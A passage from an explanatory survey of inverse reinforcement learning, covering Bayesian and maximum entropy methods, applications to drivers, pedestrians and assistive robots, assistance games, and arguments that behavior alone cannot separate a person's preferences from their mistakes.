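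Rewards that fit the same choices also give the same forecast of how people respond to a known extra cost, because adding the cost leaves the shaping terms unchanged. If the city puts a toll on road A that is worth 0.5 to the driver, both rewards predict that she will take it with probability 0.622. But suppose construction noise halves the pleasure of the riverside. The true reward again gives 0.622, but the log-policy reward assigns the riverside a value of zero, so halving it changes nothing and the forecast stays at 0.731. Rawat and Rust cite work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) that sorts such hypothetical changes into those that any fitting reward predicts correctly and those for which the forecast depends on the analyst's choice of anchor.

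## Probabilistic models that infer goals and predict movement, from 2007

Ng and Russell's program picked one reward function out of the many that fitted the behavior, and it worked poorly when people acted inconsistently. Two later methods used probabilities to address both problems. Bayesian IRL, from 2007, assigns a probability to each candidate reward function, while maximum entropy IRL, from 2008, assigns one to each path a person might take. Both use the Boltzmann formula, and researchers soon applied them to prediction as well as inference, with taxi drivers, pedestrians and people steering robotic arms.

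### A probability for every reward function

Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends the observer's inference in the commuter example from two candidates to a whole reward function. Every state has an unknown reward, and each recorded action is evidence about all of these rewards at once. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(α Q*(s, a)), where Q* is the optimal Q-value and α has the same role as β.

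The prior encodes what the analyst knows in advance. If most states are worth nothing to the person, a Laplace distribution is suitable because it peaks sharply at zero. For a journey with a few attractive goals, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a beta distribution, which favors the two ends of the range. For adventure games, they use a prior that links the rewards of neighboring states, since a locked door no longer matters once the player has the treasure. Ng and Russell's algorithm is a special case of the Bayesian one. It returns the most probable reward under a Laplace prior if the expert acts optimally and the observer knows the whole policy.

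The posterior has no closed form, so the program samples from it. It starts from a random list of rewards, proposes a small change to one of them, and compares the new list's posterior probability with the old one's. It always accepts a more probable list, and accepts a less probable one with a chance equal to the ratio of its probability to the old list's. In the long run it visits each list in proportion to its posterior probability. Finding the optimal policy for each list takes the most computation, but neighboring lists usually share the same policy, so the program updates the policy only when another action becomes better than the policy's current one.

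An assistant still has to act despite this uncertainty. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the policy with the smallest expected loss is the optimal policy for the average reward, because the value of any fixed policy is a linear function of the rewards. After the commuter's two mornings on route A, the average advantage of A is 0.881 − 0.119 = 0.762, so a car that must choose for her should take A. The proof assumes that the assistant learns nothing more about her while acting.

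To test the method, the researchers generated random problems with 10 to 1,000 states and simulated two imperfect agents. One stopped learning before it found the best policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. Bayesian IRL came closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's algorithm did, and its policies lost less value. Neither agent followed the Boltzmann formula, so the method has some tolerance for a wrong human model. But the agents were close to optimal, and the researchers could measure the error in the inferred rewards only because they had set the true ones.

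### The least committed distribution over paths

Abbeel and Ng's feature matching can't distinguish between very different behaviors that produce the same feature counts. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could match both totals by avoiding interstates and bridges on every trip but one, and driving in circles for 136 miles on that trip.

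*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a companion paper by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), chooses the matching distribution with the highest entropy, −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ), where ζ is a path. Entropy is high when the probability is spread evenly, so this distribution favors no path more than matching the counts requires.

Write f_ζ for the feature counts of path ζ, and f̃ for the average counts in the recorded trips. The problem is to maximize the entropy under two constraints: the expected counts Σ P(ζ) f_ζ must equal f̃, and the probabilities must add up to 1. Attach a vector of Lagrange multipliers θ to the first constraint and a multiplier λ to the second. Setting the derivative with respect to P(ζ) to zero gives

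−log P(ζ) − 1 + θ · f_ζ + λ = 0.

The logarithm of each path's probability is therefore θ · f_ζ plus a constant that is the same for every path. Making the probabilities add up to 1 gives

P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ · f_ζ) / Z(θ), with Z(θ) = Σ_ζ′ exp(θ · f_ζ′).

The multipliers are now the reward weights, and θ · f_ζ is the total reward of the path. This is the Boltzmann formula again, with β = 1 and whole paths as the options, but this derivation does not use McFadden's unseen shocks.

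Suppose a commuter has three routes, with 0, 1 and 2 miles of riverside, and her trips average 1.3 riverside miles. One distribution with this average gives the second route 70% and the third 30%, which implies that she never takes the first, an assumption the average doesn't support. The maximum entropy solution has θ = 0.466 and gives the three routes 19%, 31% and 49%.

To find θ, maximize the likelihood of the recorded trips. The average log-likelihood is θ · f̃ − log Z(θ), and the derivative of log Z(θ) is the model's own expected feature count, so the gradient is

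f̃ − Σ P(ζ | θ) f_ζ,

the observed counts minus the expected ones. With θ = 0 the commuter's three routes are equally likely and the model expects 1 mile of riverside. The gradient is 1.3 − 1 = 0.3, so the program raises θ, and it stops when the model also expects 1.3. If outcomes are certain, the likelihood has no false peaks for the program to get stuck on.

Two sweeps over the road network give the expected feature counts without listing every path through the city, which would be impossible. The backward sweep starts at the destination and computes, for each road segment, the combined weight of all the ways to finish the trip from there. The logarithm of that weight is the soft value in Rust's model. The ratio of weights at a junction gives the probability of each turn. The forward sweep starts at the origin and uses these probabilities to compute the expected number of times the driver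 uses each segment, which determines the feature counts.

The principle assumes a specific pattern of human error, although it sounds as though it adds no assumptions. A path whose reward is 1 lower than another's is always e ≈ 2.72 times less likely, whatever the reason it is worse. If people err in some other pattern, θ has to change to account for the difference.

### Junctions, forks and label bias

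Ziebart and colleagues criticize Bayesian IRL for comparing actions one junction at a time. In their example, three routes with the same reward lead from A to B. At the first junction the driver can take route 3 or a road that later forks into routes 1 and 2. The optimal Q-values at that junction are equal, so Bayesian IRL gives route 3 half the probability and routes 1 and 2 a quarter each. On the way back the fork comes at a different point, and the probabilities change although the driver's wishes haven't. Ziebart and colleagues call this distortion *label bias*, and in bad cases the best route isn't the most probable one. In the example, the maximum entropy model gives each route a third of the probability in both directions.

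Rawat and Rust point out that the problem comes from using optimal Q-values. With soft Q-values, the road that forks has a value log 2 ≈ 0.693 higher than route 3, so the driver takes it with probability two-thirds, and each route again has probability one-third.

But giving each route a third is sometimes the worse forecast. If routes 1 and 2 differ only in their last hundred yards, most drivers would probably treat them as one, like the red bus and the blue bus. It would then be more accurate to give route 3 a half and routes 1 and 2 a quarter each.

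### Random outcomes and causal entropy

Traffic makes the outcome of a turn uncertain, and the 2008 model handles this only approximately. It multiplies the weight of each path by the probability of the chance events along it, which assumes that randomness has little effect on behavior. The probability of an action then depends on the average of exp(reward) over its possible outcomes, rather than on the exponential of the average reward.

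Suppose a ring road is always worth 1, and a tunnel is equally likely to be clear, and worth +2, or jammed, and worth −2. The tunnel is worth 0 on average, so at β = 1 a driver who maximizes expected reward with Boltzmann noise takes it with probability 0.269. The 2008 model gives the ring road a weight of e = 2.72 and the tunnel a weight of ½(e² + e⁻²) = 3.76, so the tunnel's probability is 0.58. The model predicts that most drivers will choose the tunnel because the clear outcome contributes almost all of the tunnel's weight.

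The error also distorts the rewards inferred from behavior. An analyst who watches a driver take the tunnel 27% of the time can make the model fit only by lowering both tunnel rewards by about 1.3. The model then fits perfectly but wrongly implies that the driver dislikes tunnels.

Ziebart, Andrew Bagnell and Anind Dey corrected this in 2010. Rawat and Rust explain that the entropy of a whole path includes randomness in the world as well as in the person's choices, which biases the model toward risky actions. *Causal entropy*, E[−Σ log π(a_t | s_t)], counts only the randomness of each choice given what the person knows at that moment. With discounting, each term is also multiplied by γᵗ. Maximizing causal entropy under the same feature constraints gives the Boltzmann policy with soft Q-values, so Rust's 1987 model and the 2010 model assign the same probabilities. Where outcomes are certain,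 causal entropy equals path entropy, and the two versions of maximum entropy IRL agree.

### Twenty-five taxi drivers

In *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues treat modeling human behavior as recovering a utility function that depends on the situation. They tested this on driving in Pittsburgh, using GPS data from 25 taxi drivers who covered more than 100,000 miles in about three months. The road network had over 300,000 segments. The researchers split the recordings into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy.

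The first analysis described each path by 22 counts, such as miles of each type of road and the number of hard left turns. Ziebart and colleagues trained on a fifth of the trips and predicted the other 7,403 from their starting points and destinations. The maximum entropy model's most likely path shared 78.8% of its distance with the path the driver took, compared with 77.3% for the junction-by-junction model and 72.4% for the fastest route. The lead over the junction-by-junction model is small on this measure but looks larger in the probabilities. The maximum entropy model gave the average recorded trip nearly three times the probability that the junction-by-junction model did.

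*Navigate Like a Cabbie* used the same drivers with more training data. Ziebart and colleagues also added traffic reports, time of day and a separate term for every road segment to the reward, then tested the model on three tasks using held-out trips. They compared it with Markov models, which count what drivers did before at the same place, and Predestination, an earlier method that assumes people move efficiently toward their destination.

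| Task | Markov model | Other method | Maximum entropy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn, correct | 86.2% | 46.4% (random guess) | 93.2% |
| Route, distance shared | 62.5% | 72.5% (fastest route) | 82.6% |
| Route, at least 90% shared | 30.1% | 44.0% (fastest route) | 61.0% |
| Destination, error after 20% of the trip | 8.50 km | 7.26 km (Predestination) | 5.81 km |
| Destination, error after 80% of the trip | 6.94 km | 3.95 km (Predestination) | 3.98 km |

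The Markov models had too little data to make good use of information about the driver's destination. As the researchers divided the map into more destination cells, fewer past trips matched each one, and accuracy in predicting turns fell from 85.8% with a single cell covering the whole map to 59.3% with four million cells. The reward-based model learns from all trips at once, because it assigns the same reward to a mile of interstate wherever the driver is heading.

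The program uses Bayes' rule to infer the driver's destination. For each candidate, it divides the total weight of all paths there from her current position by the total weight from her starting point, then multiplies by the prior. Suppose the total weight at the start was e⁻⁵ for both downtown and the airport, and after a few minutes it is e⁻⁴ for downtown and e⁻⁷ for the airport. The ratios are e¹ = 2.72 and e⁻² = 0.14, so with equal priors downtown has a probability of 0.95.

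The same cost weights were used to predict turns and routes and to infer where someone was going. The inferred destinations could be checked against where each trip ended, but the weights themselves could not be checked. Ziebart and colleagues wanted to recommend good routes, but evaluated predictions instead because they found the quality of a recommendation hard to assess. The weights are also harder to interpret because each road segment has its own cost, and a high cost may mean that few drivers know the street.

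Drivers probably want more than speed. Ziebart and colleagues cite an earlier study of 102 drivers in which only 35% of 2,517 trips followed the fastest route. They also asked 21 students to pick routes between familiar places in six situations, such as rush hour and after snow. For the pair of places the students knew best, no more than eight chose the same route in any situation, and only six students kept to one route in all six. The taxi model nevertheless uses one set of weights for all 25 drivers.

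### The same idea in Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Matt Barnes and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that learned from more than 8,000 times as many trips as the Pittsburgh dataset contained. Rawat and Rust describe the preferences it captures as trade-offs among traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. At that size, even the two sweeps over the network are too slow, so Barnes and colleagues compressed the road graph, split the world into regions, and applied the noisy human model only to the first part of each trip. For the rest, they assumed that the driver takes the best path, which requires much less computation.

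The reported 16–24% gain in route quality is an improvement over Google's earlier method in matching the routes that people actually took. Like the Pittsburgh result, it measures prediction, though with far more evidence. One published example shows that a learned reward can correct an error in the map rather than reflect something drivers enjoy. In Nottingham, the map data marked a useful road as private because of a gate that in fact never closes. Drivers used the road anyway, so the program gave the gated segment a large positive reward, which improves the recommended routes.

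### Pedestrians, and people watching a moving dot

In 2009 Ziebart, Nathan Ratliff and colleagues applied maximum entropy IRL to people on foot, in *Planning-Based Prediction for Pedestrians*. Their model learned from recorded walks how strongly people avoid different parts of a room, inferred each walker's likely destinations from the path so far, and forecast the rest of the path. A robot that used these forecasts to plan its own movement was better at staying out of people's way. Because the model ties this avoidance to features such as closeness to an obstacle, it can produce new forecasts after someone moves the furniture.

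Psychologists were meanwhile asking whether people infer each other's goals in the same way. Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum used the name *inverse planning* for the hypothesis that an observer imagines how someone with each possible goal would plan, then applies Bayes' rule. In *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009), they showed participants short animations of a figure moving around walls among three marked places. The animation stopped at various points, and participants rated how likely each place was to be the goal. The researchers computed the same judgments with several models that all assumed Boltzmann-noisy planning.

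In the first experiments, the model that matched people best allowed the figure to change its goal on the way, and the model's inferences correlated above 0.9 with the average ratings. A model with one fixed goal did worse because, after the figure seemed to change its goal, the model still gave weight to early evidence that people had already discounted. When the animations suggested a stop on the way, a model with intermediate goals fitted better.

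These results concern how observers reason. The experimenters drew the paths, so there was no walker's real goal to check the participants' or the models' inferences against. People might share the model's assumptions, and both could still be wrong about a real pedestrian's goal.

### Helping before the goal is certain

A robot that helps someone reach for a cup has to start moving before it knows which cup the person wants. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015), by Shervin Javdani, Siddhartha Srinivasa and Andrew Bagnell, addresses this problem. A person steers a robotic arm with a joystick, and the program uses maximum entropy IRL to turn the joystick movements into a probability for each object. A common approach at the time was to predict one goal and blend the robot's help with the person's steering once the prediction was confident enough. Javdani and colleagues instead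 had the robot choose the movement with the lowest expected cost over all the goals, weighted by their probabilities. If two likely cups are both on the left, the arm can move left before it is clear which one the person wants.

Finding the best movement would require planning for everything the robot might learn later, which takes too much computation. The method instead assumes that the robot's uncertainty about the person's goal will disappear after the next step, so the robot never moves just to find out what the person wants. In a user study, people finished faster and steered less than with the blending method, but their opinions were mixed, and some disliked giving up control.

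Fast inference also matters when people and robots cooperate as equals. Dragan describes an online study in which 234 people solved routing puzzles together with a simulated robot. Teams finished significantly faster when the robot replanned after each target the person reached than when it kept to its original plan. Another version used Bayesian inference to predict the person's next target, so the robot could replan before the person got there.

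On a road the robot also has to consider how its own movement will change what the person does. Dragan recounts work published in 2016 by Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues, including Dragan herself. They first learned a reward function for human drivers with IRL. The autonomous car then predicts that a human driver will take the car's plan as given and choose the best response:

u_H*(u_R) = the actions u_H that maximize R_H(x, u_R, u_H),

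where x is the starting situation, u_R is the car's planned sequence of actions and R_H the human's total reward. The car searches for the plan that works out best for itself once it has allowed for the response, carries out the first action, and plans again.

Cars that treat people as moving obstacles may wait forever to merge. Sadigh's car sometimes merged in front of a driver because its model predicted that she would slow down. At an intersection where the car did better if the human went first, it backed up slightly. People could read this as an invitation to go, although nobody had programmed that signal. In a driving simulator, the car scored significantly higher on its own reward function than a car that treated people as obstacles. The gain depends on people braking as predicted, so the same merge becomes dangerous if R_H is wrong or the driver is looking at her phone.

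Some assistive robots use separate models to infer what a person wants and predict how they will move. *Learning Human-Aware Robot Policies for Adaptive Assistance* (Qin, Ban and colleagues, 2024) uses simulations of a robot that feeds or washes a person. One component forecasts the person's joint positions from recent movement, without using a reward. Another estimates how much the person minds spills and excessive force. Because the components are separate, good motion forecasts provide no evidence that the estimated preferences are right.

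### Updating β while someone walks

A robot with a fixed β keeps making confident forecasts even after a person does something to which the model assigned a very low probability. In Fisac and colleagues' system, a quadcopter instead updates its probability distribution over β with every step the person takes.

1. The robot measures the person's latest movement u.
2. It multiplies its belief in each value of β by P(u | x; β, θ), the probability of that movement under the Boltzmann formula, and rescales the results to add up to 1. About ten values of β are enough.
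3. It computes the probability of each next movement by averaging over β, and repeats this step by step to get a map of where the person may be at each future moment.
4. It discards any planned position where the chance of a collision exceeds 1%, and looks for the fastest path through what remains.

Between measurements, it also moves the belief slightly back toward equal probabilities, because a person who was predictable a minute ago may no longer be. Older evidence therefore counts for less.

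For example, suppose β is equally likely to be 0.1 or 3, and a direct step toward the goal is worth 1 more than a sidestep. The person takes a direct step with probability 0.953 if β = 3 and 0.525 if β = 0.1, so the robot predicts one with probability 0.739. Then she sidesteps a coffee spill that the robot can't see. A sidestep has probability 0.047 if β = 3 and 0.475 if β = 0.1, so the probability that β = 3 falls from 0.5 to 0.09. The predicted probability of a direct step drops to 0.56, the map of her possible positions spreads out, and the robot gives her more room. If the robot forgot nothing, she would have to take four direct steps to bring the probability that β = 3 back to about a half.

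The robot can also update its belief about the goal and β together, as Lu and colleagues' later grocery-store program does. When a full joint belief would take too long to compute, the robot keeps a single running estimate of θ and updates only its belief about β, given that estimate.

To test the method, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them while a simulated quadcopter crossed the same space. They compared a robot that inferred β with robots that held it at 0.05 or 10. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three did about equally well. When people had to walk around an unseen spill, the robot that inferred β usually kept further away from them and reached its destination sooner. In the last setup, people walked to two known goals and then back to the start, which wasn't on the robot's list. All three robots kept similar distances from people, but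 the one that inferred β was several seconds faster.

The recorded people could not react to the quadcopter, and the researchers assumed that real ones wouldn't either. The 1% limit is also weaker than it sounds because, to save time, the program takes the highest collision probability at any single moment as the probability for the whole path. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is optimistic and rely on frequent replanning to compensate.

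### What a low β means

A low β means the robot's model fits the person's behavior badly, but the robot can't tell whether she is careless or pursuing something that none of the candidate rewards includes. In the last quadcopter test, people walked efficiently back to the start, but the robot's β fell because their destination was missing from its list.

A third possibility, between these two, is that someone strolling through the room doesn't mind walking an extra meter, though the quadcopter's model measures every detour in meters. The size of a reward can't be separated from β by observing her choices, so the formula describes a careless person and an unhurried one in the same way.

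The cause hardly matters for a robot that only has to keep out of the way, since a wide forecast is prudent in every case, but it matters a lot for inferring what a person wants. Lowering β makes each observation count for less. At β = 0.1, the commuter's two mornings on route A would raise the probability that she prefers scenery from 0.5 to only 0.55, compared with 0.881 at β = 1. This is appropriate if she is careless, because her slips will average out as the data accumulate. But if the reward family lacks the feature she cares about, more data will not add it, and the observer will remain uncertain among rewards that are all wrong.

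Patterns in the errors can help tell these cases apart. Carelessness should scatter people's steps in all directions, so if many people veer left at the same spot, there is probably something on the floor. Fisac and colleagues suggest re-estimating the other parameters when confidence drops. But people can also make the same mistake in the same place, and researchers have since found tasks on which Boltzmann rationality predicts people no better than chance. A consistent pattern then shows that the model is wrong, but not whether the error is in the reward or the noise.

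### From a posterior to helpful action

A robot that has inferred a driver's reward by IRL could pursue that reward for itself. But a household robot that watches someone make coffee, for example, shouldn't learn to get coffee for itself. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a different setup, which is now often called an *assistance game*. A person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward r(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where a_H is the person's action and a_R is the robot's. The person knows θ, but the robot has only a prior over it. The robot therefore does best by giving the person what she wants, which it has to learn from her behavior.

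Ramachandran and Amir's rule of acting on the average reward is no longer enough, because the robot can learn more and its actions affect how much it learns. Suppose a self-driving car has watched the commuter take route A twice. If it picks A, there is a 0.119 chance that she prefers the other route, in which case the choice would reduce her reward by 1. If the annoyance of being asked would reduce her reward by only 0.05, the car should ask before the trip. Javdani's robot would never ask, because it assumes it will learn her preference without asking.

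Dragan notes that someone who knows a robot is learning from her will act differently than she would alone, and will try to teach it. She might take an especially scenic detour to make her taste obvious, and a car that treats this as ordinary driving will overestimate how much she likes scenery. Dragan also reports a proof that a robot has a reason to accept human oversight if it treats orders as evidence about the reward it should pursue. An order to stop is then evidence that continuing would be worse than the robot had estimated.

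The robot asks questions and defers only while it is uncertain, and how quickly the uncertainty disappears depends on the human model. After ten mornings on route A, the car assigns a probability of about 0.00005 to the commuter preferring speed. Even over a year of 250 trips, the expected loss from guessing wrong is about 0.01, well below the penalty for asking a question, so the car stops asking. If she has driven A only because nobody told her about B, the car will reach the same conclusion from the same ten mornings and will not mention B.

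## Whether a person's wishes can be told apart from their mistakes, from 2015

The car never mentions route B because its human model allows for only one kind of mistake, an independent random slip. It needs a better model of the commuter's errors, but since 2015 researchers have argued that no amount of data about what a person does is enough to learn one.

### Perfect prediction that leaves mistakes unmarked

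In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano imagines a program with unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The program has to find any reasonable representation of roughly what that person wants. Christiano calls this version of the problem "easy" because data and computing power are unlimited, but he considers it far from solved.

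The program can predict what the commuter will do by looking it up in the table. But to help her do better than she does alone, it must also know which entries are mistakes. Suppose the table shows that she would switch from A to B if a friend told her about B, which suggests that taking A was a mistake. Suppose it also shows that she would switch after a month of clever advertising. To treat the friend's remark as information and the advertising as manipulation, the program needs a standard that the table doesn't contain.

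Machine learning researchers normally judge a model by its accuracy. Christiano points out that a perfectly accurate model of a person can only imitate her, mistakes included. Any improvement on her behavior has to come from the error model, which specifies what parts of it to drop, so he calls the error model "the main affair". More training data won't provide one, because two models can predict all the same actions, and so be equally accurate, but label different actions as mistakes.

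He accepts that the problem is manageable in narrow domains such as driving across town, where people come close to what they want and treating their remaining errors as noise works well enough. He doubts that this approach will work for designing a city or running a company. He also doubts that modeling how people fall short of their goals would be any easier than modeling their behavior completely. There isn't even an obvious ideal to measure people against. He thinks the most likely principled answer to what the human brain is optimizing is something like reproductive success, which an assistant should not pursue on someone's behalf.

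### Behavior as a planner applied to a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) formalized this worry in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which maps any reward function to a policy, so the person's policy is π = p(R). The planner represents all of the person's rationality, ignorance and bias. It is a reward-conditioned human model, with R in place of θ.

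Rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the policy picks a single action in each state. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because a state can include the person's whole history. The observer knows π and the environment perfectly, so he would learn nothing more by watching. He wants to recover p and R. Any pair with p(R) = π is *compatible* with what he knows.

Their first result is that every reward function belongs to some compatible pair. Pick any R, and let the planner be the rule "output π, whatever the reward". Armstrong and Mindermann themselves call the proof trivial, but it means that behavior rules out no reward at all until the observer assumes something about the planner. In Bayesian terms, the probability of the behavior given a reward is

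P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) P(p),

which has no value until someone supplies P(p), the prior over planners.

An assistant this ignorant can do a lot of harm. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2017 proof by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever the assistant does, some reward in the allowed range makes its loss at least half of the worst possible loss. Suppose it must choose between two routes for the commuter, one worth 1 to her and the other −1. A wrong choice loses 2. Tossing a coin loses 1 on average, whichever route she prefers, and no other rule has a better worst case, even with years of records of her driving.

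A sufficiently different second environment removes most of the ambiguity that remains when the human model is known, but it may not help when the planner is unknown. At β = 1, the driver's choices at the junction before and after the rerouting implied that the river was worth 1.11 more than the estate. Suppose instead that the estate is worth 1.11 more and that β = −1, which describes someone who tends to pick the worse action. The formula multiplies β by the Q-value, so the two minus signs cancel and every probability in every environment stays the same. Analysts rightly ignore negative values of β, but the recorded drives are equally consistent with them.

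### Simple explanations that are useless

When several hypotheses fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest one, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this rule doesn't help here, because some of the simplest explanations are useless. For example, a driver might want to reach work early but use the slow road because she doesn't know about the fast one. All of the following pairs fit her behavior.

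| Planner | Reward | What an assistant pursuing that reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Keep her on the slow road |
| Perverse: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Send her any way but her own |
| Indifferent: does what she does, whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | Anything at all |
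| Reasonable: takes the best road she knows | More for arriving earlier | Tell her about the fast road |
| Reasonable planner, negated | Less for arriving earlier | Make her late |

The greedy planner reproduces her behavior because her action has the highest reward in every state. A planner with perfect foresight would do the same, since copying her earns the maximum at every step. The perverse pair is the greedy pair with both parts negated. The negative of any planner treats a reward R as the original would treat −R, so negating both the planner and the reward leaves the behavior unchanged.

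Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs the thing in question. Their argument has three steps:

1. Take the simplest compatible pair (p, R), whatever it happens to be.
2. Apply p to R. This takes only a few more instructions and gives π.
3. Write the reward that gives 1 for following π, and attach the greedy planner, which is a short loop that compares the rewards of the available actions.

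The greedy pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest pair. The perverse and indifferent pairs are just as simple to build from π. Negation is also a short operation, so the reasonable account of the driver has a counterpart of about the same length in which she hates arriving early and is bad at avoiding it.

A standard simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for every extra bit of length. If the reasonable account were 100 bits longer than the greedy pair, the odds against it would be 2¹⁰⁰ to 1, and no further data could change them, because both accounts predict the same actions. The greedy pair's reward is closely related to the log-policy reward, which also only copies behavior.

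Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. If running time counts as well as length, the indifferent pair still scores well, because it takes about as long to run as the policy itself. Limiting the complexity of the reward still allows the reward of zero, and limiting the complexity of the planner still allows the greedy planner. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs. But a mixture that uses the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in the others could meet this requirement, and Armstrong and Mindermann see no reason to think a reasonable account would be simpler.

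### What the theorem does not establish

The length of a program depends on the programming language, and a contrived language could express the reasonable account in a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, one that can express steps such as negation briefly. They acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

A larger gap is that Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum length, but only conjecture that the reasonable pair isn't. One of their arguments concerns anchoring, a bias in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, changes what that person will pay for goods. A reasonable account would have to specify the size of this bias in every situation and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also cite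 evidence that Americans and Indians explain the same conduct differently, and note that thousands of years of thought about rationality have produced no simple recipe for it.

These arguments make it likely that the reasonable account is long, but they don't show that it is longer than the shortest program for the behavior. If brains settled on what they want and then planned for it, that shortest program might work the same way. The degenerate pairs, which are built from the behavior, would then contain the reasonable pair and be slightly longer, so Occam's razor would favor the reasonable pair. Its negated twin would still differ from it in length by only a few bits. The conjecture seems plausible to anyone who shares Christiano's picture of human decisions as the product of many interacting processes, but nobody has proved it.

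The argument may also seem to prove too much, since a physicist could explain every event in history by an empty starting state and a law that lists the events. This wouldn't matter for forecasting as long as the list was right. It does matter for an assistant, because two accounts of a person that predict the same actions may imply that the assistant should do opposite things.

The theorem doesn't limit how well people's behavior can be predicted, because it assumes an observer who already predicts perfectly. It also doesn't show that people lack real wishes, or that finding them requires many assumptions.

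### Assumptions that behavior cannot supply

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They compare this to David Hume's argument that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be. But they don't think the problem is hopeless, because people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgments often agree. The theorem applies to human observers too, so people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from behavior alone.

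Some of these assumptions are so natural that analysts make them without comment. Two examples are that β is positive, which rules out the driver who tends to choose the worse road, and that the reward of the economists' anchor action is fixed in advance.

What people say about their wishes can't by itself show what they want, because speaking is also behavior. If the commuter says "I'd rather get there sooner", Christiano's lookup table would already include that sentence, and under the greedy pair the commuter says it because there is a reward for saying those words. To use the sentence as evidence, the observer has to assume that people usually mean what they say when they have no reason to mislead. This modest assumption helps a great deal, but the observer still has to decide which statements to believe. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which people's answers about their own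 values varied with the order of the questions, and others in which people revised their view of what was rational after hearing an argument.

Looking inside the person's head may also help. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand, but Bob's confident play suggests that his is even stronger. She decides to stay in. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his manner that he will win. These rewards are opposites, but her decision fits both. An observer who could see that her calculation used the cards and ignored Bob's manner would conclude that she wanted the money. But the observer would first have to know which part of her brain represents the cards, and interpreting brain activity requires assumptions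 of its own.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest a broader approach, using a prior based on *resource rationality*, the idea that many apparent errors are sensible uses of limited time and computation. Acting from habit, for example, saves the effort of planning. Such a prior favors planners that pursue a goal as well as their limits allow, and it gives more weight to decisions that people made after longer thought. It would make a planner that used a lot of computation to find the worst option very unlikely. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say only that this "may avoid" the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified.

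Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered the idea and were skeptical. They write that many biases may have been efficient in the environment in which humans evolved, but that working this out in practice seems extremely difficult and would require assuming that people's goals are roughly evolution's goals. The objection about goals is weaker against a prior that limits only how people compute and leaves their goals open. The practical difficulty remains, because the analyst has to specify how much effort each kind of thinking takes, and a wrong estimate can make a mistake look like a wish. How well specific models of bias work despite this difficulty is a separate, empirical question.

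The assumptions can be useful without singling out one reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose a method that keeps every reward consistent with the evidence and chooses the option with the best worst-case result across them. They also show how to measure the performance lost to the remaining uncertainty. The method is useful once some assumption about the planner has narrowed the set of rewards. Without one, the set contains every reward, and the cautious assistant is back to choosing at random.

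### Measuring errors on tasks with a known goal

Another reply is to study people on tasks where what they want is fairly clear. Rawat and Rust give the example of a tennis player serving. An analyst can set the reward at 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, which makes it easier to infer from the player's serves what she believes about her chances. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem and answers it similarly, by collecting behavior on tasks whose rewards are known or can be labeled. A program can then learn from these examples how behavior and reward are related.

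Suppose 70% of a city's drivers take the slow road each morning, and a planner wants to know how many of them like the view. Everyone who likes the view takes the slow road, and so does everyone who doesn't know about the fast one. The planner pays a sample of drivers to arrive as early as possible, and 40% of them still take the slow road, so he concludes that 40% of drivers don't know about the fast road. If x is the share who like the view, then x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.7, which gives x = 0.5. If he had ignored mistakes, he would have estimated that 70% like the view.

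This calculation assumes that people make the same mistakes on a paid test as on an ordinary morning. If the money led some drivers to check a map, the share who overlook the fast road on ordinary mornings might be 60%, in which case only 25% of drivers would like the view. The planner can't tell which figure is right from the ordinary mornings alone. The planner must also assume that drivers in the test want the money. That is a normative assumption too, but it is much safer than guessing what people want from their drive to work.

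The method works best where errors on the test resemble errors in daily life and someone can state the test's goal. A test that measures a person's mistakes in choosing a career is harder to imagine, because nobody can say in advance what the right answer would be.

### Inferring only the nearer goals

An assistant may not need to know what a person ultimately wants. In Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, also by Christiano, an ambitious learner infers preferences over very long-term outcomes, so that it could carry on if its user died tomorrow. A narrow learner infers the subgoals the user is pursuing now, such as scheduling a Tuesday appointment without inconveniencing anyone or fixing a bug without introducing others, and corrects only errors that the user would recognize as errors.

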